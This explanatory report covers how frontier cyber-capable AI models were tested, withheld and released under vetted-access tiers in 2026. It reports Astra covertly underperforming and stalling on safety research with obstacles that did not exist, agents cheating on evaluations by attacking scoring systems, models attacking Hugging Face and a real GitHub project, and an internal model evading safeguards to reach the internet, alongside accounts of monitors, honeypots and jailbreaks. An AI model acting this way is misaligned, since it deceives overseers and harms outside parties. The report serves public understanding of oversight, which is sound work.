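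Outsiders can't yet confirm the browser and operating-system attacks, which are the most important evidence for the September rating. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the affected maintainers. Once patches exist, the company could name the products and let independent experts inspect the exploits and the records of Astra's work, to check that the exploits worked and that nobody had helped the model.

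### Weak scaffolds and small budgets

A model can fail a test because the testers gave it a poor scaffold. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in Semgrep's whole-file test but found it with Vidoc Security's scaffold, so a developer that used only Semgrep's method would have underestimated the model. AISI expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance would also improve the results of its own tests, and Engadget reports that AISI treats the Zero Energy scores as a minimum.

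The token budget matters more as models become able to work for longer. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its tests limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million. Under the February limit, that run would have ended after about 3% of its tokens, and the model would have appeared unable to solve the range.

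Even a large token budget may be too small to show what a model can do. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its earlier ranges, and the model was still making progress when it reached the limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how difficult a task models can solve and how fast they appear to improve. Testers therefore need to report the budget with every score. They can also plot success against tokens used to see whether results have levelled off. If the threshold included a budget, testers would know how many tokens to allow.

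### Cheating

Agents sometimes get a good score without doing the task, by looking for the expected answer, attacking the computer that checks their work, or taking some other shortcut that the testers overlooked. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An undetected shortcut makes the score too high. But a model that breaks into the scoring system has still demonstrated hacking ability, so testers can't simply discard such a run as a failure.

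To make cheating harder, OpenAI ran a newer version of ExploitGym that keeps the agents offline. It also used the benchmark's hardest tasks to build a "honeypot", a test with fake targets as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI describes a similar test but reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and doesn't explain the difference.

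The result for Astra is encouraging, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges that this limits what its tests of Astra's behaviour can show. According to thezvi, OpenAI saw more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, so later honeypots may be harder to interpret.

### Astra's quiet underperformance

A model may also secretly do less than it can. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had done this in some safety research. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, OpenAI's researchers had noticed the model adding unnecessary preparations, abandoning solutions that worked and blaming obstacles that didn't exist. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, says OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

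OpenAI tested whether the apparent purpose of a coding task affects a model's performance. It used pairs of technically identical tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring points in the safety tasks and 16% in the capability tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference between the two.

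*OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the gap fell from six percentage points to 0.75 when OpenAI left out every run in which Astra's recorded reasoning mentioned even a brief ethical concern. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by half. Both results suggest that Astra was too cautious about work it found suspicious. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities to influence a decision about its release, but couldn't rule out motives that didn't appear in the recorded reasoning.

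The report provides less evidence about exploit tests. OpenAI describes cases in which Astra narrowed the scope of exploit research without clearly explaining why. But the paired tasks involved ordinary coding, so nobody can use the gap between 10% and 16% to correct Astra's exploit scores.

Astra's Critical rating holds even if the model underperformed on some tests, because its working exploits show what it can do. Underperformance is a greater problem when a model scores below a threshold, because its developer might conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability when it has only made less effort. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform in evaluations undetected when instructed to do so. The newsletter Transformer quotes the company as saying of covert underperformance that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Developers can reduce the risk by comparing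 several versions of a model and several descriptions of the same task, but a low score is still weaker evidence than a working exploit.

### Tests that caused harm

Testing itself caused harm in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The same month, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted a real GitHub project during an AISI test. The attack failed, but the October review by AISI and Anthropic found that the model had continued after recognising that it could harm a real person (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

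Making tests safer can make them less realistic. OpenAI says that AISI had allowed internet access in its ranges so that agents could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the models had to build or repair tools that an attacker might have downloaded.

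## The decision to withhold a model

In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text. Dario Amodei, then the company's research director, warned that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it within a year, and the concerns later seemed somewhat overblown, according to The Indian Express' *Mythos shock*. In April 2026 Amodei, by then the head of Anthropic, made a similar case for holding back Claude Mythos Preview. This time Anthropic could point to working exploits, which are much easier to test than a fear about misleading text.

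### The argument for a delay

Anthropic never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but its announcement and the technical report by Carlini and colleagues depend on five claims:

1. The model gives many people a new power to do serious harm.
2. Defenders can't adapt to that power immediately.
3. The developer's existing safeguards wouldn't reliably stop people from misusing the model.
4. Nobody else offers the public a model with the same power.
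5. Selected defenders can use a delay to make important software safer.

If all five are true, the developer should give the model to selected defenders first and make everyone else wait. The argument also assumes that the wait harms the public less than the attacks it prevents would. Anthropic acknowledged that such models would have "myriad other benefits" outside security, but it didn't estimate what people would lose by getting those benefits later.

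Mythos Preview could do things that publicly available models couldn't, as its ExploitBench results later confirmed. There is less evidence that many people would gain these abilities, and it comes mainly from Anthropic's account of engineers without security training who got an exploit overnight.

The claim that defenders needed time is easier to accept. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Even careful companies take days to install a patch.

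Anthropic said in April that it still had to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs. According to later figures from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5% in tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not OpenAI's separate filters. But they show that a developer can improve its safeguards within a few months, so weak safeguards justify withholding a model only until the developer has fixed them.

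Rivals were likely to catch up soon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Fischer (2026, *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's New AI Model?*) that Mythos was the culmination of a general trend in AI, which other developers were also following, and wasn't qualitatively different from earlier models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By October, Anthropic was already saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

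Selected defenders did use the delay, though companies with paid staff repaired their software much faster than volunteers did. Choosing the right defenders in advance is also hard. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with Anthropic's models, but they refused the requests. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead. Anthropic had by then released a guarded version of Mythos to the public, so the refusals came from its safeguards and not from the original delay. But no one choosing partners in April could have known that Hugging Face would need help three months later.

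The claim that nobody else offers the same capability will usually stop being true first, because the developer can't control its competitors. Once a rival offers a comparable model, attackers can use that one, so the withheld model would no longer give them a new capability. Meanwhile, defenders waiting for access to the withheld model may have nothing as good. Some of the reason for waiting remains if the rival's safeguards are strong, but if they are weak, further delay mostly hurts defenders.

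In November, seven months after the announcement, Anthropic knew of patches for only 12% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. A developer that waited for everyone to finish repairs might never release the model, so the delay is likely to end when the developer trusts its safeguards or when a competitor makes waiting pointless.

### Mythos Preview, February to June 2026

In an October post on X, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic first had models of this class in February 2026. A comment in the forum thread *joanv's shortform* dates the start of internal use to 24 February. Anthropic's staff therefore had the model for six weeks before the company announced it.

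During those weeks, a small team used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The team also found that it was far better than the previous model at building working exploits. Carlini and colleagues warned that attackers might gain more than defenders in the short term "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models".

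On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available and founded Project Glasswing to use the model defensively. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

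Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in free use of the model. Afterwards they would pay $25 per million tokens they sent and $125 per million tokens it generated. The company also donated $4 million to open-source security. Maintainers outside the programme could apply for access.

Anthropic said it eventually wanted everyone to be able to use models this capable, but only once it had better safeguards. It planned to test the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model, so that a mistake would do less harm.

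In June, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. Dianne Penn, the company's head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release. The decision to release Fable seems to have depended on the safeguards rather than on whether defenders had caught up, since in late May few of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects had a known patch.

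In his October post, Amodei said releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational". He thought Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In return, he said, many companies had secured their systems before hackers could easily get models with similar abilities. He added the programme could have gone better in some ways.

The extra delay was shorter than the roughly four months from February to June, because developers need time to test any new model before release. Amodei didn't say when Anthropic would otherwise have released this one. The public restriction lasted about two months, from the April announcement to the release of Fable.

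### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI reached its decision about Astra much faster. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It published this conclusion the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

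Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the delay perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber risk. That is plausible if "slowing" refers to development, but Anthropic had already delayed a release for the same reason in April.

On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. It began the rollout two days later but kept the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

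The table compares the two decisions.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for waiting | Attackers might gain first, and safeguards were too weak | OpenAI could not rule out that the model had crossed its written threshold |
| What the company held back | Public release | Public release and some training, testing and other internal work |
| Condition for release | Safeguards that block the most dangerous outputs | Safeguards against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model |
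| Who could use the model meanwhile | Roughly 50 outside organisations, and Anthropic's staff | OpenAI's staff and selected outside testers |
| Time from announcement to wider release | About two months | 27 days |

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so it assessed this particular model and the state of the world's software. OpenAI applied a rule it had written in advance, and doubt was enough to trigger it. The rule made the decision easier to predict, although OpenAI still had to judge for itself when its safeguards were adequate.

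Anthropic's delay gave outside defenders time to search their own software, whereas OpenAI mainly used its delay to secure its own systems and improve Astra's safeguards. A long head start for defenders would have achieved less in August, because models of similar ability with safeguards were already on sale. The 27 days don't measure the effect of the threshold alone. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that Astra was already some weeks late because the company had paused everything after the attack on Hugging Face.

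### Why OpenAI's rules apply before release

OpenAI describes two ways this kind of model could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use it to attack others, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody authorised. Restricting who can buy the model helps with the first problem, but the second can arise whenever the model has tools and a connection to other computers, including during training, before any customer has access.

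Reinforcement learning makes this risk greater. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. A model skilled at finding flaws may find one in the sandbox meant to contain it. If breaking into the computer that keeps the scores is easier than doing the task, training can strengthen the habit of breaking in.

OpenAI didn't learn of its agents' attack on Hugging Face for about a week. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had until then mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools.

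After the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then reviewed each type of work before allowing it to resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August.

In the new monitoring system, detectors first examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which review the model's actions and recorded reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the monitored activity.

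Theft is also a danger, because someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the safeguards the developer applies to its customers. OpenAI's August rules therefore included stronger encryption and tighter protection for the parameters.

These are good reasons to apply rules during development, but a threshold at the Critical level comes too late to address all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face even though OpenAI had rated it only High. OpenAI has partly corrected this by requiring its new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools on models at least as capable as Sol. The controls are still incomplete. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training again in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

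In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when it couldn't control a model. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted better protection against theft of the model's parameters and better evidence that the model would behave as intended. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, but Lotz mentions only the delay in training.

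### Did the warning serve as advertising?

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) says that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", though he thinks Anthropic's caution was justified. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who regard the company's warnings as scaremongering for marketing. It notes that Anthropic released Fable only two months after describing Mythos Preview as too dangerous for the public.

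Anthropic had commercial reasons to attract attention. The day before the announcement, it said its annualised revenue had risen to $30 billion, from $9 billion at the end of the previous year. Glasswing also introduced large companies to an expensive product. LiFO's *Είναι το Mythos της Anthropic τόσο έξυπνο και δυνατό που καταντά επικίνδυνο;* notes that they would eventually pay five times as much for Mythos as for Opus. In Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, the columnist Parmy Olson describes Anthropic as presenting itself as responsible while rushing to get Mythos ready for the market and preparing to sell shares to the public.

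Anthropic's shares were up 8% on the day Amodei announced the company's later delay, a six-week pause in training, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. One day's trading is weak evidence, because many other things affect a share price, but it suggests that investors don't necessarily treat caution as a loss.

Anthropic had said in April that it would release models of this class once it had better safeguards, which makes the timing of Fable's release less suspicious. Amodei's reply on cost also has some force, since Anthropic gave up two months of wider sales while competitors were catching up. But he doesn't estimate the lost revenue, and the publicity may have won some of it back. thezvi accepts that the decisions Amodei lists in his post were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. He doesn't say whether the Mythos decision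 was one of these.

LiFO treats Google's decision to join Glasswing as a sign that the threat was real, because Google competes directly with Anthropic. This is only moderate evidence, since Google makes a browser and an operating system that attackers constantly study, and it would want free access to a good flaw-finding model even if Anthropic had exaggerated the threat. The exploits themselves are better evidence, and Anthropic's warning can be true even if the company benefits from it.

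### Claims that outsiders couldn't check

Many of Anthropic's claims in April concerned unpatched flaws that it couldn't safely describe in detail, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of the claims hard to verify.

In April, Anthropic published hashes of documents describing software flaws and exploits that it had not yet made public. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing even one character produces a different code. Anthropic promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recalculate the code and confirm that the company hasn't changed the document. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the flaw is serious or that the model found it without help.

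Outsiders could check some of the flaws that already had patches. Willison found the fix in OpenBSD's public code, where developers had added it three weeks earlier among lines about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl who said that AI-written security reports had recently become much better. Their comments support the general trend, but they weren't about Mythos Preview.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to the model, tested it more directly later in April. The model solved 73% of expert-level security challenges, far more than earlier models, according to The Indian Express. The challenges were mostly puzzles from security competitions, so the results don't confirm Anthropic's claims about browsers and operating systems. But together with the academic exploit tests published in May, they provided much more outside evidence that the model was exceptional.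 The objection was therefore strongest when the model was announced, because governments and companies first had to decide then how seriously to take the announcement.

### Large American firms first

Project Glasswing gave some of the world's richest companies a tool that their smaller competitors couldn't buy. Willison called this bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners", but accepted it as a reasonable trade-off to give trusted teams more time. Small software companies outside the project had to wait, even if hospitals or power stations used their software.

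Anthropic chose partners whose systems make up a large part of what attackers can target. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including small companies and people in other countries. This is a good reason to begin with widely used software, but doing so doesn't help a company that needs to check its own code, which no partner will repair.

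The launch partners are all based in the United States, and Anthropic didn't name the other organisations in its announcement. It also presented the model as a reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. The Indian Express describes alarm over the model's abilities among regulators in India and elsewhere, who had to prepare for a threat that American companies could study directly.

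According to Mint, Anthropic privately briefed the Financial Stability Board, an international body based in Switzerland that monitors risks to the financial system, on Mythos's cyber risks. Briefings can help officials plan, but they don't let a foreign bank search its own software. LiFO adds that Glasswing could also work against the American government, which has long collected zero-days to use against its adversaries and can no longer use the ones that partners repair.

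Giving every company the full model at once would have been fairer in one sense, but would have made it much harder to keep attackers out. Anthropic could have reduced the unfairness by reserving places for small firms and foreign organisations, or publishing the criteria it used to choose partners.

### Anthropic as judge in its own case

Anthropic built Mythos Preview, ran most of the early tests, decided it was too dangerous for general release and chose who could use it. LiFO says such claims normally deserve scepticism, because the company benefits when people believe its model is better than any before it.

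Anthropic published its February Risk Report on the same day that its staff began using Mythos, and a thread on joanv's page discusses why the report did not cover the model. The company's policy requires a risk report to cover internal models if Anthropic determines that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public ones. A commenter suggests that the danger may not have been clear yet. That is possible, but outsiders couldn't judge whether Anthropic had applied its policy properly to a model they didn't know it was using.

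Anthropic has proposed giving some of this power to others. In April, it suggested that an independent body including companies and governments might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In June, Amodei called for binding rules modelled on aircraft regulation, including mandatory technical testing of frontier models. He has also supported letting the government block releases.

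Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI questions how far that support goes. He criticised a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, arguing that it would override parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's models. Amodei replied in his October post, conceding that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better and citing the Mythos delay as evidence of the company's good faith. The delay does show that Anthropic was willing to give up some sales, but Calvin's complaint was about who should have the power to stop a release when the company won't.

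## Vetted access, split releases and blocking safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its strongest model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards that blocked or weakened its help with risky work, mainly in hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer of these, and only a small group of vetted partners could use it. Anthropic has kept this split in later models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

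Most customers lose little by using the guarded version. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss in security work is presumably much larger, but for cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's comparison includes scores only for Mythos.

In a split release, only the safeguards separate the public version from the restricted one. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of disguising requests so that a model gives help its developer forbids, therefore gets much of what the vetted partners have. Three days after the launch, the US government cited a suspected jailbreak in an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both versions.

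Restricting one model also achieves less as the others improve. Opus 5.5 is on general sale, but with its safeguards off it scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. By autumn, the hacking help a customer could get from Anthropic depended more on the safeguards applied to them than on the model they used.

### Refusals, filters and weaker substitutes

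OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards against misuse. It trains its models to refuse forbidden requests. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that categorize requests and answers and can block those that look like part of an attack. Some classifiers examine the model's internal activity instead of the text, which may help when an attacker has made the wording look harmless. OpenAI also searches past use for signs of abuse.

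A developer can block a flagged request or pass it to a weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Anthropic diverted some requests away from Fable 5 and accepted at launch that this would affect some legitimate security work. Diversion is less disruptive than blocking because the customer still gets an answer, but that answer may be worse than the one they paid for.

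Long tasks need a different kind of check, because the danger may arise from something the model does hours after a harmless request. OpenAI runs a monitor on Astra that can halt a task when the model seems to be doing something nobody authorised. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex can then review the action and let the task continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt work with no obvious connection to security.

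Anthropic also distinguishes between requests it will never allow and those it allows for some customers, according to Cycode, a security company in its verification programme. Writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk have almost no defensive purpose, so Anthropic blocks both for everyone. Exploiting a vulnerability can be legitimate, so Anthropic may lift that block for a customer it has vetted.

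### What the refusal figures measure

Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests in OpenAI's own collection of cyber jailbreaks, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests or explain how OpenAI chose them. The percentages aren't success rates for attacks, because a request that the model didn't refuse may still have produced a useless answer.

Attackers can rephrase a refused request and try again. If the model refused 91.5% of requests and each attempt were independent, eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting past it at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the classifiers might catch those the model misses. Repeated suspicious requests from one account are also easier for OpenAI to notice than a single one, so the refusal rate is much more useful if OpenAI also watches accounts over time.

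In August, OpenAI published a test of how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login. OpenAI intended the test to show how much more help vetted customers could get.

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's separate cyber filters removed | 2.0% |
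| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so on these requests nearly all the blocking came from the model's own training. A developer that wants to help vetted exploit researchers therefore has to train a different version of the model, as OpenAI did, rather than just switch off its filters.

GPT-5.6 Sol refused far more often in this test than in the jailbreak test. It completed 2.0% of the advanced requests without filters, but failed to refuse 41% of the jailbreaks. The tests use different requests, so they are only loosely comparable, but the results suggest that a researcher who asks plainly could be refused more often than an attacker who has learned to disguise the question.

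### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Suppose someone sends a model the weather program's code and asks it to prove that the unchecked length field lets a stranger take control. The same request, word for word, could come from one of the volunteers, a testing firm hired by a manufacturer, or a thief.

A simple rule for updating odds shows why a better classifier can't solve this by reading the request more carefully:

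*odds of misuse after reading = odds before reading × (how often attackers send these words ÷ how often defenders send them)*

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a particular request, its wording doesn't help a developer tell them apart. Suppose that one in a thousand people who ask for this kind of help is an attacker. Blocking the request would stop that attacker and 999 other people, while allowing it would help all thousand.

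The developer can distinguish attackers from defenders more accurately only with information from outside the request. If one applicant in 1,000 were an attacker, an identity check that turned away nine in ten attackers and no defenders would leave about one attacker among 10,000 approved users. But that attacker would have a model with fewer safeguards, so the developer would still have to monitor approved users.

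*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post about Anthropic's blocks, compares verification with the checks that banks must make on their customers. A bank confirms that a real person is behind each account and then establishes what activity is normal for that customer. The comparison is good, but confirming who someone is proves little about what they intend to do. A dishonest employee of a security firm can pass the check with genuine documents, and a thief can steal an honest researcher's account.

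Information about the target can help more. A company can prove that it owns a server, and a testing firm can show its contract. Anthropic requires in-house attack teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. Such evidence is much weaker for open-source software, since nobody needs permission to attack their own copy.

A customer's history can reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single message. A question about getting past a login looks routine from someone who has spent a week repairing that login page, but much less so from someone who has just been mapping a hospital's network. Because attackers can split their work into innocent-looking pieces, OpenAI has extended its monitoring across conversations for users it considers high-risk, and it makes the model refuse a wider range of their requests. However, a developer has to keep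 records of what its customers do in order to judge their history.

About a week before it released Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was "a major challenge", and that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Its caution in releasing Fable 5 suggests that it accepted many false alarms to miss fewer attacks.

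### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI runs its vetted access through a programme called Daybreak, which it split into two tiers on 10 August 2026. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models, without the separate cyber filters, for work such as searching code for flaws, analysing malicious software and investigating break-ins. These models still refuse some requests that would be especially useful to an attacker, such as testing live systems.

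Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained specifically for security work. When it opened, its newest model was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with further training in finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. In one published example, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with OpenAI's request for a tool to get past a Mac's protected password store, while GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber refused.

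GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less than Sol, and for many defenders that was probably its main advantage, because it isn't consistently more capable. It did better than Sol on ExploitGym, but on ExploitBench, with the usual limit of 300 turns, Sol did best and used fewer tokens. Sol also scored higher in a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. OpenAI rated both models High, below its Critical level.

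Individuals and organisations can apply to Daybreak. OpenAI verifies their identity, monitors their use and requires legal statements that their work is authorised. Since 1 September, every individual member has also needed a hardware security key, a device that confirms a login, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to take over an account.

OpenAI also lets Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into their own products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This can bring the models to small companies that would never apply for access themselves, but OpenAI then depends on its partners to notice a bad customer.

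OpenAI released Astra in a similar order, first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, then to paying customers with the full safeguards. In November, it gave more organisations and individual researchers access to Astra through Daybreak Blue, according to Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced a single level of access with three, all of which include Mythos 5.2. In April, roughly 50 outside organisations could use its predecessor, Mythos Preview. An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can now apply for Mythos 5.2 and expect an answer in about two days. The price has also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million tokens sent and from $125 to $40 per million tokens generated.

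The table compares the two companies' tiers as they stood in late 2026.

| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations doing defensive work | General models without the separate cyber filters | Identity checks, legal statements, monitoring, and hardware keys for individuals |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations doing advanced research or authorised attacks | GPT-5.6-Cyber and, for selected customers, GPT-6 Cyber | As for Blue, with approved networks and extra monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber |
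| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security staff, open-source maintainers and individual researchers | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Identity checks, a second login factor, stored records of use |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house attack teams, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing connections |
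| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, up to 25 users each | Attacks on systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Also a detailed review with the American government |

Neither company's top tier removes every limit. At every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Its ordinary blocks on dangerous biology also stay in place.

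Applicants for Red Team Access must prove that attacking systems is their regular work. A testing firm can submit a recent CVE credit or an industry accreditation. A firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and some evidence of recent work. These are sensible ways to keep out companies that criminals have just registered, but they also keep out honest new firms. Individuals can't get this tier, however good their record, whereas OpenAI accepts them in Daybreak Red.

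An earlier October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives reasons why Anthropic might turn an organisation down. Anthropic considers whether somebody could divert the model to another use, and whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic therefore judges an applicant's circumstances, which the applicant may be unable to change, as much as its honesty.

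Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for clients must apply again for each service, and its staff must run the model and review the results before the client sees them. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or read its raw output. It doesn't yet allow products that let customers prompt the model. These rules are stricter than selling access through partners, since they stop customers from avoiding the checks by going through an approved firm.

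Members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models. The large companies that Anthropic chose in April therefore start in the top tier, while newcomers have to show what work they can't do in the tier below.

Google initially took a simpler approach with Gemini 4 Argon, announcing it on 30 September with restricted access, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Restricting the first users can give a developer time to test safeguards, but it does not settle what later customers may do with the model.

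### GPT-6 Cyber and 948 flaws in Linux

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to selected Daybreak Red customers. It rated the model Critical. The day before the release, OpenAI had published the result of running the model on the Linux kernel, and news reports gave conflicting accounts of that result.

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) suggests that the kernel flaws the model found had been repaired. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites one outlet that described working exploits and said all the flaws were patched, and another that mentioned 948 "potential issues". OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* says its system "validated and generated patches for 948" vulnerabilities, but a generated patch is only a proposal until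 the kernel's maintainers accept it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that AI agents first selected about 7% of the kernel's code, the parts that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. Agents then reproduced 1,724 of these on isolated machines and built 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of a computer with its standard defences on. Some flaws had more than one exploit, so the exploits covered 948 different flaws, each with a proposed patch.

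The flaws were therefore more than "potential issues", but few could be called "patched" when OpenAI's team finished its analysis after ten days. By then, maintainers had accepted patches for 61 of them, about 6%, and another 43 had patches waiting to go in. OpenAI had also disclosed 304 findings it considered critical, with proposed repairs, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

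International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, so someone had presumably already found the other 360. The exploits are local, so a remote attacker would first need another way in.

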